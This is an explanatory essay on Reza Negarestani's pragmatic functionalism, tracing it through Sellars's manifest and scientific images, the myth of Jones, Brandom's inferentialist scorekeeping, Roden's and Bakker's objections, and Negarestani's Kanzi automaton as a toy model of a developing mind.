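# Reza Negarestani's pragmatic functionalism and its roots in Sellars and Brandom

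## Negarestani, functionalism and Sellars's two images of human beings

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani holds that a mind is a set of activities rather than a special kind of thing, and that people carry on these activities together by speaking a common language and holding one another to its rules. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job in a system. Negarestani's version, pragmatic functionalism, places these jobs in social practice, above all in talking and reasoning. He owes much of it to two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) and Robert Brandom, and before them to Hegel.

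Negarestani grew up in Shiraz, studied systems engineering and became known for *Cyclonopedia* (2008), which pioneered "theory-fiction" by mixing horror, Middle Eastern geopolitics and philosophy. In *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, an interview with the philosopher Fabio Gironi, he said that the book now felt like the work of a different person, and that he found Sellars and the logician Rudolf Carnap more rebellious than many self-declared radicals, though they seem dull. His turn to rationalism shows in his essays of 2014 and 2015. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), he argued that being human is a commitment, and that working out its consequences may change what "human" means beyond recognition. He developed *Revolution Backwards* (2015) from a talk on Alan Turing that he had posted in July 2014 as *The revolution is back*. He then published *Intelligence and Spirit*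 (2018), a book of nearly 600 pages. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he returned to the 2014 essay to argue against Nick Land, an early influence.

*Intelligence and Spirit* opens with the thesis that "mind is only what it does", in a passage that the publisher reprints as *It Is Only What It Does*. The wording comes from Hegel, who wrote the same of *Geist*, or spirit, his word for mind as a community of agents who recognize one another. Negarestani adds that the mind's activity is "realized by the sociality of agents", which a public language makes possible. Even the thoughts and experiences that seem most private count as such only because the people who have them belong to this shared space of rules. Many functionalists look for the functions of mind within an individual, but Negarestani looks for them among several speakers, and much of what is disputable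 in his account stems from that choice.

Negarestani's own label, "pragmatic functionalism", appears in the sixth section of *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014), where he contrasts it with two older views. "AI-functionalism" treats thought as the handling of symbols, and behavioural functionalism treats it as regularities in what a creature does. Negarestani asks instead what one must do to count as reasoning. He wants to break that ability down into simpler practical abilities, a know-how that people have before anyone writes it out as rules. Here "pragmatic" refers to practices, not to a preference for whatever works. He also speaks of a "pragmatic functionalist" understanding of mind in the Turing talk, but the first sentence of *Intelligence and Spirit* has only "a functionalist perspective". A reviewer in Triple Ampersand (2019) placed the book close to Brandom's pragmatism and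 to the "socio-functionalism" of the later Hilary Putnam.

### Functionalism and its varieties

Functionalists think beliefs and intentions are defined by what they do, as clocks are. A clock may run on a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water, and it is a clock because it keeps time, not because it contains a particular ingredient. If functionalists are right, quite different materials or mechanisms might carry out the same mental function, a possibility that philosophers call multiple realizability. It does not follow that any material will do, just as some materials can't be made into a clock. Negarestani notes that the thesis has a strong version, with no material limits at all, and a constrained version, in which the mechanisms at each level restrict what can perform the function.

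Functionalists disagree about what sort of role defines a mental state. A causal functionalist would define Anna's belief that it is raining by its typical causes and effects. Seeing rain usually causes the belief, which tends to produce other beliefs, such as that the street is wet, and together with her wish to stay dry usually makes her pick up an umbrella. A normative functionalist would define the same belief by Anna's standing among other speakers under norms, which are standards that make a performance correct or incorrect whatever actually happens. Having looked out of the window, she is entitled to claim that it is raining. She must give a reason if somebody doubts it, may not add that the sky is clear, and ought to accept that the street is getting wet.

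Suppose that Anna says it is raining but insists that the uncovered street outside is dry. On the causal definition, the missing effect is some evidence that she lacks the belief, although a causal functionalist can reply that "usually" leaves room for a tired or distracted Anna. On the normative definition, she can have the belief and be wrong about what follows from it. How often people draw the inference does not settle whether she should. But somebody must be able to hold her to the standard, or at least there must be a practice in which people hold one another to such standards, so the normative functionalist must look beyond what happens inside Anna's head. Brandom develops this thought into a full theory of meaning, in which speakers keep track of one another's claims.

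In *The Revolution is Back*, the text of the Turing talk, Negarestani names three varieties of functionalism: the "strongly normative" functionalism of Hegel and Brandom, Sellars's normative functionalism under material constraints, and the "strongly mechanistic" functionalism of William Bechtel, a philosopher of science who explains mental abilities by the mechanisms that produce them. Negarestani says a philosopher "cannot intellectually survive" without endorsing at least one of them, but he does not pick one there. He takes from Bechtel the point that the mind is special because it has the right kind of mechanisms, not in spite of having mechanisms, but the account of commitments in *The Labor of the Inhuman* is mostly Brandom's. Sellars's variety probably fits him best, because he wants rules to define what a mind does and also wants to know what sort of material could follow them.

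### The manifest and the scientific image

Brandom and Negarestani both start from Sellars's answer to the question of why we should define a belief by rules if neuroscience may one day describe everything that goes on in Anna's brain. In two lectures that he published as *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), Sellars described two pictures of human beings in the world.

The manifest image is the picture in which people first became aware of themselves as people. Its primary objects are persons, who deliberate, form habits and act in or out of character. Sellars supposed that it grew out of an older picture in which everything was a person. In that picture, a wind that blew down a house did so either on purpose or thoughtlessly, and might have been persuaded not to. People gradually stopped thinking of winds and rivers in this way. The resulting image includes careful observation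 and statistics, and Sellars excludes from it only reasoning that explains perceptible things by postulating imperceptible ones. That kind of reasoning produces the scientific image, in which a human being is a complex physical system. The scientific image is unfinished, because it would have to combine the accounts given by physicists, biochemists, physiologists and students of behaviour.

Each image is meant to be a complete account of human beings in the world, so neither can simply be treated as part of the other. Scientists' methods depend on the manifest image, since they have to look at instruments and talk to colleagues. A defender of common sense will therefore say that science cannot discard its own foundation. Sellars replied that science can depend on the manifest image for its method without depending on it for its account of what exists. A finished science could still be the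 whole truth about what there is, even though people could only have reached it through common sense.

Sellars also did not think that we could simply accept both pictures of an object. A ladder is just pieces of wood of certain shapes in a certain arrangement. A pink ice cube is harder to explain in terms of its parts, because it looks pink in every region, however small, and no arrangement of colourless particles seems to add up to that. Sellars was relying on the principle that every property of a system consists in the properties and relations of its parts. He admitted that the principle needs a defence and that he was not giving one, so a reader who doubts it can resist the argument.

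Sellars's main reason for giving science the last word on what exists is explanatory. Science can explain why we get about successfully by treating the world as full of coloured, solid objects, provided that the structure of everyday objects is similar enough to that of their scientific counterparts. Our success therefore does not show that the world really contains such objects. Sellars thought it was an illusion that common sense could explain the success of science in turn. He was also unmoved by the objection, which goes back to G. E. Moore, that we simply know there are coloured tables and chairs. We do know this within the everyday framework, but repeating what we know within it cannot settle whether the framework should be our final account of what there is.

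Persons need different treatment. When we say that a man wanted to do one thing but thought it his duty to do another, we describe him, but we also place him under standards that he may or may not meet. Sellars held that no definition in scientific terms, however complicated, could replace this appeal to standards, just as no "is" amounts to an "ought". He called this a strictly logical impossibility, though he offered only clues to the proof.

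Sellars proposed that persons can survive in a world where science decides what exists, because the language of persons does a different job from scientific language and adds no further objects to the world. To accept another human being, a dolphin or a Martian (the examples are his) as a person is to count that creature as a fellow member of a community with shared intentions of the form "we shall do this in such circumstances". This is rehearsing an intention, not classifying or explaining anything. Sellars therefore wanted to join the language of persons to the scientific image without translating it into scientific terms. We would describe our actions and circumstances as science does, and still have intentions about them. He conceded that for now we can do this only in imagination. The dolphin and the Martian matter later because membership of the widest community depends on being able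 to take part in meaningful discourse, not on anatomy.

Thinking belongs on both sides of this arrangement. Sellars wrote that there is no thinking without common standards of correctness, which relate what I do think to what anyone ought to think, and he credited Hegel with first seeing that the group has an essential part in this. But individual episodes of thinking might still be events in a brain. Sellars compared our idea of them to a chess game abroad that we follow by telegraph. We know that the pieces must have some shape and size, but we can follow the game without knowing which, because a king is whatever plays the king's part. If we conceive of thoughts by their role in the same way, nothing in principle stops neural processes from playing that role.

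Sellars did not extend this functional account to sensations. He thought we conceive of sensations by their quality, so the problem of the pink ice cube arises again for the sensation of pink. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* accordingly calls his theory of thinking "proto-functionalist" and treats his account of sensation as distinct. Anyone who concludes from Sellars that feeling is also a matter of functional role goes further than he did.

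### The myth of Jones

The telegraph example assumes that we conceive of thoughts by their role. Many philosophers since Descartes would have denied this, holding that each of us knows our own mind first and best, and gets the idea of a thought by having thoughts and noticing them. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars told a story to show that an alternative is possible.

Sellars imagined human ancestors who speak only of public things, the properties of objects in space and time. He called their language "Rylean", after Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who had tried to explain talk of the mind as talk of how people behave and would behave. These ancestors can reason and say what would happen if something else happened. Sellars then gave them two more abilities, but still no words for thoughts. They can discuss what words mean and whether statements are true. They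 can also make up simple theories in which unobserved things explain observed ones, much as physicists explain the pressure of a gas by the motion of molecules.

Then a genius named Jones appears. His neighbours' intelligent behaviour is easy to follow when they talk their way through a task, but he wants to explain why they also behave intelligently when they are silent. Jones suggests that spoken words are only the last stage of a process that begins with inner episodes, which he models on speech itself. On his theory, a hungry woman silently picks a berry and eats it because something has gone on in her that is like saying "Here is an edible object". Because the episodes are modelled on speech, they can also be about berries and can be true or false, but they involve no hidden tongue and no inner sound. Jones takes no position on what they consist of, so later scientists could discover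 that they are events in the brain.

So far thoughts are part of a theory, and people ascribe them to one another on the evidence of behaviour. In the next step they learn to report them. Tom watches Dick and concludes, "Dick is thinking that it will rain." Dick could look at the same evidence about himself and conclude, "I am thinking that it will rain." Jones now trains him, by applauding when Dick says this and the evidence bears him out, and frowning when it does not. After a while Dick gets it right without observing his own behaviour at all. He now has what we call privileged access to his thoughts. Sellars accepted that this access is real, but in the story it comes last, and it depends on concepts that Dick first learned in public. Behaviour remains evidence for thoughts, so their privacy is never absolute. (In a second episode Jones does something similar for sense impressions, with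 coloured and shaped replicas as his model instead of speech.)

Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, called the story "philosophical science fiction" and judged it the most significant of its half-century for epistemology and the philosophy of mind. The story need not be true. As deVries explains in *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*, Sellars needed only a coherent alternative to the traditional view that we *must* get our concepts of the mental from inside. One possible case of people who get them by theorizing about public speech is enough to refute that view. Whether children in fact learn them in a similar way is an empirical question that psychologists have since taken up.

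Sellars's story requires people who can discuss what a neighbour's words mean but have no notion of what the neighbour thinks. Ausonio Marras argued that this is incoherent, while Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett found it too far-fetched to take seriously. Sellars answered that meaning belongs first to spoken language, and that we describe thoughts as meaningful by extension from it. Someone who believes that words get their meaning from thoughts will reject this answer and think the story assumes its conclusion. The objection about plausibility is weaker because the argument only needs the story to be possible, though a wildly improbable story is unlikely to persuade anyone to give up the traditional view.

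The story also proves less than Negarestani needs. Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, describes the ancestors as people who already think and lack only the *concept* of a thought. Jones teaches them to talk about their thinking. *Intelligence and Spirit* opens with the stronger thesis that thinking itself depends on a public language. To support this thesis, Negarestani needs the other argument, from the 1962 lectures, that there is no thinking without common standards. A critic might accept the story of Jones and reject that argument.

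Negarestani can take from the story the idea that "thought" names a role. Jones's theory doesn't specify what the inner episodes consist of. Sellars used this to allow that they could be states of the brain, and Negarestani uses it to allow that they could be states of other things as well. In the first part of *The Labor of the Inhuman*, he separates sapience, the capacity to use concepts and give reasons, from sentience, the capacity to sense and respond, and insists that they differ in function, not structure. If so, a human body is one thing that can support sapience, and what else can is an open question.

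In the Turing talk, Negarestani presses the point against people who declare that machines can never think or have purposes. He asks how they know this if they cannot say which activities make up a mind. This is a fair reply to someone who flatly refuses to consider the matter, but it also applies to anyone who declares that some machine *does* have a mind without being able to list those activities. Negarestani overstates his case when he accuses his opponents of "full-blown mysticism", because someone could suspect that only living tissue can do what minds do and give reasons that others could examine. Both sides need a description of the role that is detailed enough to distinguish a creature that makes a claim from one that only makes the right noise.

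## A parrot, a thermostat and a speaker: how Sellars and Brandom explain concepts

Brandom likes to introduce his theory of concepts with a parrot. A trainer could teach the bird to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it might get this right as often as a child who says the same words. In *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, Brandom (2016) denies that the parrot is describing anything. It does not know that red things are coloured, or that they cannot also be green all over. If the child also knows that the red thing is a raspberry, she can conclude from her report that it is ripe and eat it. If asked how she knows that it is red, she can say that she is looking at it, and she takes her words back if it turns out to be green.

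Brandom makes the same point with an invented word. Suppose that someone has a wand that lights up when it points at anything "grivey". She finds that cats and doorknobs are grivey, but dogs and window shades are not. She may never make a mistake, but she has no idea what she has found out about the cats, because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey. She learns just as little from coloured stickers on boxes in an attic until she finds out that the owner wants to throw out the boxes with red stickers and keep those with green ones. For Brandom, a description is a classification with consequences. A creature that has learned its responses, or that can respond to complicated combinations of features, labels things better than the parrot does but still doesn't describe them.

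Brandom also compares a speaker with a thermostat, which turns on the furnace when it registers a cold room. The furnace coming on is an effect, but a consequence in Brandom's sense is something that a speaker *ought* to accept or do. Once Anna has said that it is raining, for example, she ought to accept that the street is getting wet. If the furnace stays off, the thermostat has not drawn the wrong conclusion. Its owner may call it faulty, but that judgment applies the owner's standard.

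We also use the child's words differently from the parrot's. When the parrot squawks, we can infer that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell tuned to red light. We can infer this from the child's report too, but we can also use what she said as a premise in our own reasoning and hold her responsible for the claim.

Brandom requires a speaker to master only some of a concept's connections with other concepts, and he doesn't say how many. That makes it hard to say whether a two-year-old who has just learned "red" has the concept, or whether a real parrot that could answer questions about colours would have it. He doesn't mind if people call mere labels a kind of concept, as long as they don't then credit the labeller with everything that comes with describing. But he rules out a creature with exactly one concept, which would be in the same position as the person with the wand.

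### Meaning as a role in a language

Brandom took this view of description from Sellars, who had asked what we are doing when we say what a word means. Sellars thought that "'Rot' means red" classifies the German word by its job, rather than relating it to a colour. An English speaker learns from it that "rot" plays in German the role that "red" plays in English, much as we might explain an unfamiliar chess set by saying that the little elephant is a bishop. He supported this with words such as "und". "'Und' means and" has the same form, but hardly anyone believes that "und" stands for an object. In "Meaning as Functional Classification" (1974), he used dots as special quotation marks, so that •red• covers any word in any language that does what "red" does in English.

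This helps only people who already know what "red" does in English, so Sellars also had to describe the role itself. He did so with three kinds of move, which the philosopher David Roden summarizes in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*. In a language-entry move, a speaker goes from perceiving something to saying something, as the child does when she sees the raspberry and says "That's red". In a language-transition move, the speaker goes from one claim to another, here from "That's red" to "It's ripe". In a language-exit move, the speaker goes from a claim to an action, such as eating the raspberry. The parrot responds to red things with a sound but goes no further. The thermostat responds to cold by turning on the furnace, without making any claim that someone could dispute.

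The transitions need not be logical ones. Sellars held that Anna's earlier inference from the rain to the street getting wet is good as it stands because of what "rain" and "wet" mean, and that accepting it is part of understanding those words. He rejected as a dogma the view, common among philosophers, that her reasoning is valid only if we add the unstated premise "If it is raining, the streets get wet". Brandom adds that the extra premise explains little, because we would be crediting Anna with a hidden grasp of logic that she shows only by telling good inferences from bad ones, which is the ability we set out to explain. He also points out that we can define logical validity in terms of these everyday "material" inferences. An inference is logically valid if it is good and remains good whatever we substitute for its non-logical words. He thinks nobody has found a way to define good material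 inferences in terms of logical validity, so a child can have concepts before she has any logic.

### Commitments, entitlements and scores

In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom (2015) describes how philosophers of language over the past century have tended to study either meaning, as Gottlob Frege and Rudolf Carnap did, or what people do with words, as the later Wittgenstein did. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he tried to explain meaning by what people do with words. His view, inferentialism, is that the meaning of a sentence lies in what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. He explains these relations by what speakers do when they make claims.

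To claim something is to take on a commitment, which others may rely on and may ask the speaker to defend. The speaker is entitled to that commitment if she can defend it or if nobody has reason to challenge her. Brandom uses commitment and entitlement to distinguish several relations between claims. Anyone committed to "It is red" is also committed to "It is coloured". Someone entitled to say that there was lightning is normally entitled to say that thunder will follow, though she might be wrong. "It is red" and "It is green all over" are incompatible, because commitment to one takes away entitlement to the other.

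Speakers keep track of all this for themselves and for one another, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. No one keeps an official score. The philosopher David Lauer explains in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism* (2009) that each scorekeeper needs two records for every other speaker, one of the commitments the speaker acknowledges and one of those she has really taken on, in the scorekeeper's view. Roden's example is a woman who sees a masked figure climbing a skyscraper and says that it is Spiderman. She does not know that Spiderman is Peter Parker. A listener who does know will count her as committed to the claim that Peter Parker is up there, although she would deny it.

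Scores change when speakers correct one another, as in a story that Sellars told in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". John sells ties, and his shop has just acquired electric light. He holds up a tie and says that it is green. His friend Jim says that it isn't and takes him outside with it, where John sees that it is blue. John wonders whether it was green indoors and has changed colour. Jim replies that ties do not change colour because somebody carries them through a door. Back in the shop, John learns to say that the tie looks green but is blue. Sellars wrote this long before *Making It Explicit*, but in Brandom's terms the scores would run roughly like this:

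| | John's score for himself | Jim's score for John |
|---|---|---|
| In the shop: "It is green" | Committed to "It is green"; entitled, because he can see it | Committed to "It is green"; not entitled, because the lamp misleads |
| In daylight: "It is blue" | Committed and entitled to "It is blue"; has withdrawn "It is green" | The same |
| Back in the shop: "It looks green, but it is blue" | Committed and entitled to "It is blue"; not committed to "It is green" | The same |

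At first, John and Jim agree about what John has claimed but disagree about his right to claim it. By the end, John has the same visual experience and probably still feels an urge to call the tie green, but he has learned to resist it. Saying "It is green" would commit him to the tie's not being blue and to its matching a green jacket in the street, while saying "It looks green" commits him to neither. "It looks green" still carries some commitment, since he could say it insincerely and Jim could draw conclusions from it about John's eyes or the lamp. But John can't be wrong about the tie's colour, because he hasn't said what it is.

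Sellars used this point against the many philosophers who have treated how things look as the foundation for the rest of our knowledge. He thought that reports of how things look depend on our ability to say how things are. We are rarely wrong about how things look because, when we report it, we withhold the claim that might have been wrong. John could not withhold the claim that the tie is green unless he knew how to make it. He also has to know something about how colors look under lamps and in daylight. So there could not be a language in which people only reported how things looked to them. Similarly, the myth of Jones was meant to show that talk of inner episodes need not come first.

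A practice can involve keeping score without being a language. Chess players keep track of what each move permits, but a move is neither true nor false. Lauer also points out that some norms depend only on agreement. If everyone thinks that a bow is the proper greeting, then it is. Claims about ties are different, because everybody in the shop could agree that the tie was green and be wrong. Brandom's explanation is that scorekeepers always distinguish between what a speaker takes to be so and what is so, and know that others will apply the distinction to them. They can agree that there is a difference without agreeing on what is so. Critics such as John McDowell doubt that this is enough, because they think that to an outsider "what is so" might just be one more scorekeeper's opinion.

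### The Labor of the Inhuman

The woman who saw Spiderman committed herself to more than she knew, and Negarestani built both parts of *The Labor of the Inhuman* on this feature of commitments. In the first part, he argues that committing oneself to something means taking on whatever further commitments it brings. People who never ask "what else?" have said almost nothing, however sincere they are. If the further commitments conflict with the original one, the speaker has to revise something, as John did.

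Negarestani applies this to the commitment to being human. To keep that commitment, people must work out what being human involves. He thinks the ability to give and ask for reasons sets humans apart, and that without it "human" would name a biological fact that carries no obligations. Since a reason can be judged only by further reasons, every part of the traditional picture of human beings is open to revision, whether it comes from biology, religion or habit. In the second part, Negarestani compares this revision to an acid that works backwards from the consequences of a commitment to its starting point. He calls the project "inhumanism", though he thinks only a humanist can begin it.

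To use Sellars's Martian as an example, suppose Anna believes that people should have a say in their government because they can give reasons and answer for what they do. She also assumes, without thinking about it, that all people belong to her species. She never meant to commit to anything about Martians, but if a Martian turns up and argues with her about taxes, she cannot keep both beliefs. Negarestani stresses that this differs from drawing out a conclusion already in the premises, because new information can cancel an inference that was good before, as the news about the lamp did in the tie shop.

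But Anna could resolve the conflict either by admitting the Martian or by deciding that giving reasons was never what mattered. The revision that Negarestani expects therefore depends less on the structure of commitments than on his claim that reasoning is what matters about being human. Someone who thinks that the ability to suffer matters at least as much could accept everything Brandom says about scorekeeping and still reach a different conclusion. In his summary of the thesis, *The Inhuman (shortened version)* (2022), Negarestani says that humanists who believe in a fixed human essence and anti-humanists who debunk it are making the same mistake. He prefaced the summary by saying that he now had objections to it, which he left for another occasion.

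### Roden's and Bakker's objections

Brandom and Negarestani explain thought in terms of norms, so they need to say what determines which norms a community follows. Roden thinks they cannot. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule, adapted from Saul Kripke, that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so her past answers don't determine which rule she was following. How she *would* answer with larger numbers doesn't determine it either, because she might be prone to mistakes, and mistaken answers would fit her tendencies but break the rule.

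Brandom accepts both arguments. He proposes that norms exist because creatures treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. In the simplest cases they do this by rewarding and punishing, which animals without language can do. A ticket-taker makes tickets count as permission to enter by letting in the people who have them.

Roden, following Anandi Hattiangadi and Daniel Dennett, replies that the same problem returns. The ticket-taker's behaviour fits the rule that ticket-holders may enter, but it also fits the rule that they may enter if they were born within five miles, and even the rule that nobody may enter, if each admission counts as a mistake. We could say that he *judges* that ticket-holders may enter, but a judgement already has meaning, which Brandom wanted to explain by norms. Or we could say that the norm of a practice is whatever norm a competent interpreter would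 find in it. Then we need to know what makes someone an interpreter, a question Brandom himself had pressed against Dennett.

Roden concludes that nobody has shown that every serious intelligence must be a speaker who answers to public standards. He imagines an agent that can change its own structure in arbitrarily fine detail. He argues that such an agent would have no use for talk of beliefs and reasons, because it could not help the agent predict the effects of its changes. He offers this only as a conceivable case, but if it is possible, Negarestani's account leaves out some intelligences.

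R. Scott Bakker, a fantasy novelist who also writes on philosophy, goes further and suspects that there are no norms of the kind Brandom describes. *Unnecessary Mechanism* (2013) quotes him as saying that normative judgements are "ways our brain naturally mischaracterizes its own activity". In *From Scripture to Fantasy* (2017), Bakker supports this with Daniel Kahneman's work on remembered pain. Patients who look back on a painful procedure judge it by its worst moment and its end, regardless of how long it lasted. If memory drops something as basic as duration, Bakker asks why we should trust philosophical reflection to reveal what thinking is, since we would not notice what it left out. That essay criticizes the philosopher Adrian Johnston, but Bakker had also attacked the case for explaining thought by norms in a post on Brandom, which he mentions in *Reason, Bondage, Discipline Bakker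 on Brassier* (2015).

The evidence about pain bears only indirectly on Brandom, because it concerns what people can learn by looking inward, whereas Jim corrects John in public, over a tie that both of them can see. Bakker can still say that a philosopher's theory of what Jim is doing comes from reflection and has the same blind spots. But he also says that we *mis*characterize our brains, and getting something wrong means falling short of a standard. He might reply that he can call a theory wrong without accepting Brandom's theory of what "wrong" means. That seems fair, but he would then need another way to explain how a mistaken description differs from one that merely has different causes.

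Lauer has the best answer to Roden. He concedes that an observer who only records what people do and whom they punish will never find a norm that binds them. To find out what they mean, the observer has to start keeping score with them, and so has to judge for herself whether their claims are correct. Lauer compares the outside observer's position to a diving platform and the scorekeeper's to the pool below. From the platform one can see patterns that no swimmer sees, but one cannot swim there. On his reading, Brandom promised to say what people must do to count as talking, not to translate talk of meaning into talk of behaviour. One can keep that promise without being able to say, from outside, what people are talking about. Lauer thinks that anyone who demands proof from outside that people really mean something is making the same mistake as the sceptic who demands proof that other people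 have minds.

*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog post in reply to Roden, adds that norms may not need to be perfectly definite. Each further case and correction rules out some odd readings. If the ticket-taker waves through a visitor from the other side of the country, the five-mile rule looks much less likely. Later participants settle more of what remains, as judges do when they apply a law to a new case and must make sense of earlier rulings. Brandom describes this kind of reasoning in his later work on Hegel.

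These replies deal fairly well with the charge that Brandom's account is circular, because people who already speak can explain their norms from within their own practice without reducing them to anything else. They are less helpful in explaining how norms began, since judges and observers who join in already have a language. Brandom says that speaking animals came from animals that did not speak, and not by magic, so he needs to explain the steps between them. The ticket-taker was supposed to be one of those steps, but Roden's objection to that example still stands unless a partly definite norm is enough to start with, which is plausible but has not been shown. Lauer's reply also doesn't remove Roden's doubt about strange intelligences. We recognize a fellow reasoner by reasoning with it, and if we fail, it may not think, or it may think in a way we cannot join.

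## The automaton Kanzi: how Negarestani separates the functions of mind from their material

Negarestani inherits Brandom's problem of how creatures without a language could come to have one, and he wants an answer that covers machines as well as animals. In *Intelligence and Spirit*, he works on it by imagining an automaton called Kanzi that starts with little more than sensors and ends up speaking with others. Moynihan explains in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (2019) that the name honours a bonobo who learned to use an artificial language, and who once signed for a stick and a marshmallow near a fire and then made himself a dessert. The automaton also toasts a marshmallow, after it has learned to think about an objective world.

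Negarestani adds Kanzi's capacities in layers. He takes their order from Kant, who held that we can know objects only because the mind combines what the senses deliver, in steps Kant called syntheses. *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI* treats these steps as functions that something must perform for there to be knowledge, without specifying what performs them.

### From sensing to judging

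Suppose that Kanzi is in a room where a red ball rolls behind a box and comes out on the other side. (The ball example is not Negarestani's.) At first Kanzi has only sensors and some means of moving. It can turn towards a bright light, much as a thermostat turns on a furnace. But its impressions arrive jumbled together, and it cannot yet distinguish the red of the ball from the brown of the box.

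Kanzi next places its impressions in space and time, a step Kant called the synthesis of apprehension. The red is now to the left of the brown, and a moment later it is closer. Negarestani adds that Kanzi must be aware, without using concepts, of the order in which things affect it. A camera takes one frame after another, but it does not register that one came later. This awareness lets Kanzi respond to movement as well as to colour and brightness.

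When the ball goes behind the box, Kanzi can wait for it on the far side only if it has a memory that retains earlier impressions and combines them with present ones into a stable image. Kant called this the synthesis of reproduction and attributed it to the imagination, which can represent an object that is no longer in view. Kanzi can now chase things and search for them, as many animals do, but this doesn't yet show that it thinks the ball is behind the box.

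Negarestani does not think Kanzi is judging yet. Its memory links the views of the ball, but it has no rule that makes it *correct* to count them as views of one ball. If a blue ball comes out instead, Kanzi's prediction fails, but it has not retracted a claim. It needs a concept, which Kant thought of as a rule for deciding which impressions belong together. Negarestani compares this to building a toy robot out of Lego. The bricks are the images, and the design is the concept of a robot. The design determines what bricks to use and how to join them. Without it, a builder could still join bricks that happen to fit, but no brick would count as being in the wrong place.

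An essay on Sellars in the journal Glass Bead explains why more sensing would not enable Kanzi to judge. What Kanzi sees *of* the ball depends on where Kanzi stands. Seeing it *as* a ball already means having a thought such as "this red ball in front of me", which contains the claim that this is a ball. The ball can cause a state in Kanzi's sensors, but causing a state is not the same as giving a reason, and only a state with the form of a claim can support another claim or conflict with it. Someone who thinks a surprised animal has discovered a mistake will not accept this. Negarestani's early stages fall short of judgment only if Sellars and Brandom are right that a mistake requires a standard somebody could hold the creature to.

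Negarestani admits that he can describe Kanzi's wordless awareness only by analogy with our own thoughts. He considers this circularity harmless because our concepts grew partly out of dealings with the world like Kanzi's, so we can use them to see the order in those dealings. We can also use the analogy to work out what we must add to Kanzi, which is whatever would make the description literally true. This is a useful way to draw up a specification, but it is weak evidence that the specification is right, since Negarestani chose Kant's order before Kanzi turned out to need it.

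### Kanzi's guardians

Kanzi gets the missing standards from two adult automata, S and M, who already speak. Through them it becomes what the philosopher Jay Rosenberg called a CHILD, a "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree". When Kanzi says "ball", its guardians treat the word as a claim and correct Kanzi if the thing is an orange. In time it can correct them too. Moynihan describes the education that follows as a curriculum for a child machine, an idea Negarestani develops from Turing. Kanzi learns to look for structure in the world and in its own thoughts, until it can call itself "I" and refer to itself and its guardians as "we".

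Negarestani then admits to a "sleight of hand". In *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, Urbanomic's excerpt from the book's sixth chapter, he points out that guardians who speak are themselves general intelligences, so he has assumed what he set out to construct. He thinks he could legitimately replace them with human beings, but this would hide the main difficulty, which is that general intelligence depends on language and the story has not explained where language comes from. The Kanzi story explains how a newcomer could learn an existing language, but it leaves open Brandom's question about the first speakers.

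Negarestani asks how sounds could become symbols, symbols combine into sentences, and sentences acquire meaning. To explain meaning, he turns to ludics, a theory by the logician Jean-Yves Girard in which two players challenge and answer each other's moves. He hopes to derive meaning from the exchange itself. A move's meaning would depend on how it fares against the replies others could make, and nobody would have to assign it beforehand. This is close to Brandom's picture of speakers who defend their claims, but it is more formal, and a formal game requires somebody to have already decided what counts as a move. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019) calls this approach the book's most novel contribution but still lists the emergence of normative judgements among the questions it leaves open.

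### What a toy model can show

In physics, a toy model leaves out most of the detail so that physicists can see how a few assumptions work together. Negarestani adds that such a model should make its own assumptions explicit. He also distinguishes small toy models, which simplify a single theory, from big ones, which combine several theories even if they seem incompatible, like general relativity and quantum mechanics. Kanzi is a big toy model because it draws on neuroscience, developmental psychology, linguistics and computer science as well as on Kant. Negarestani thinks that AI researchers have too often taken a method that works in one area, such as manipulating symbols or finding statistical patterns, and turned it into a theory of the whole mind.

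A model like this can show that one ability presupposes another, or that a theorist has quietly assumed something, as Negarestani did with the guardians. It cannot show that anyone could build Kanzi, that children acquire these abilities in the same order, or that no other route leads to a mind. Negarestani says that we learn from a toy universe by breaking it in the real one, so he expects parts of it to fail. (He revised the developmental picture himself in 2026.)

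The essay's title also describes us as the toy model. Negarestani argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine or group of machines with at least all human abilities, should mirror what we do without copying how we are built. He thinks even this is not enough, because we might mistake an accident of human experience for something that every mind needs.

His main example is time. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole may have no direction of time, just as space has no up or down. People on the earth's surface call the direction towards its centre "down", and living beings in some region of the universe would likewise call the direction towards that region's less probable states "the past". Negarestani distinguishes the modest conclusion, that we cannot infer what time is like from how we experience it, from the stronger one that its direction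 is probably a bias of ours. The modest conclusion is enough for the Kanzi example. Kanzi must put its impressions in some order, but it may not need our kind of memory, our tenses or the sense that time flows.

### Realization and implementation

Before he wrote about Kanzi, Negarestani tried to explain what it would take to move the functions of mind from one material to another in *Revolution Backwards* (2015), subtitled "Functional Realization and Computational Implementation". A system *realizes* a function when it comes to perform that function, and *implements* an algorithm when it physically carries out the algorithm's steps.

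When John sold the tie, his function at the till was to hand back the right change. He could do this by subtracting the price from what the customer paid, or by counting up from the price. These are different algorithms for the same function, and either could run in John's head, on an abacus or in an electronic till. We could not learn that the electronic till was giving change from a list of its currents, or what it was made of from its algorithm. Some functions involve no algorithm. A heart, for example, pumps blood without calculating anything.

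A functionalist therefore need not think that the mind is a computer. In the first part of *Revolution Backwards*, Negarestani examines what it means to combine functional and computational descriptions of the mind, and notes that neither functionalism nor computationalism is a single theory. Functionalists have worked on problems in metaphysics, meaning and engineering, while computational theories of mind cover different classes of computational complexity. In the 2014 talk on which the essay is based, he endorsed both functionalism and computationalism.

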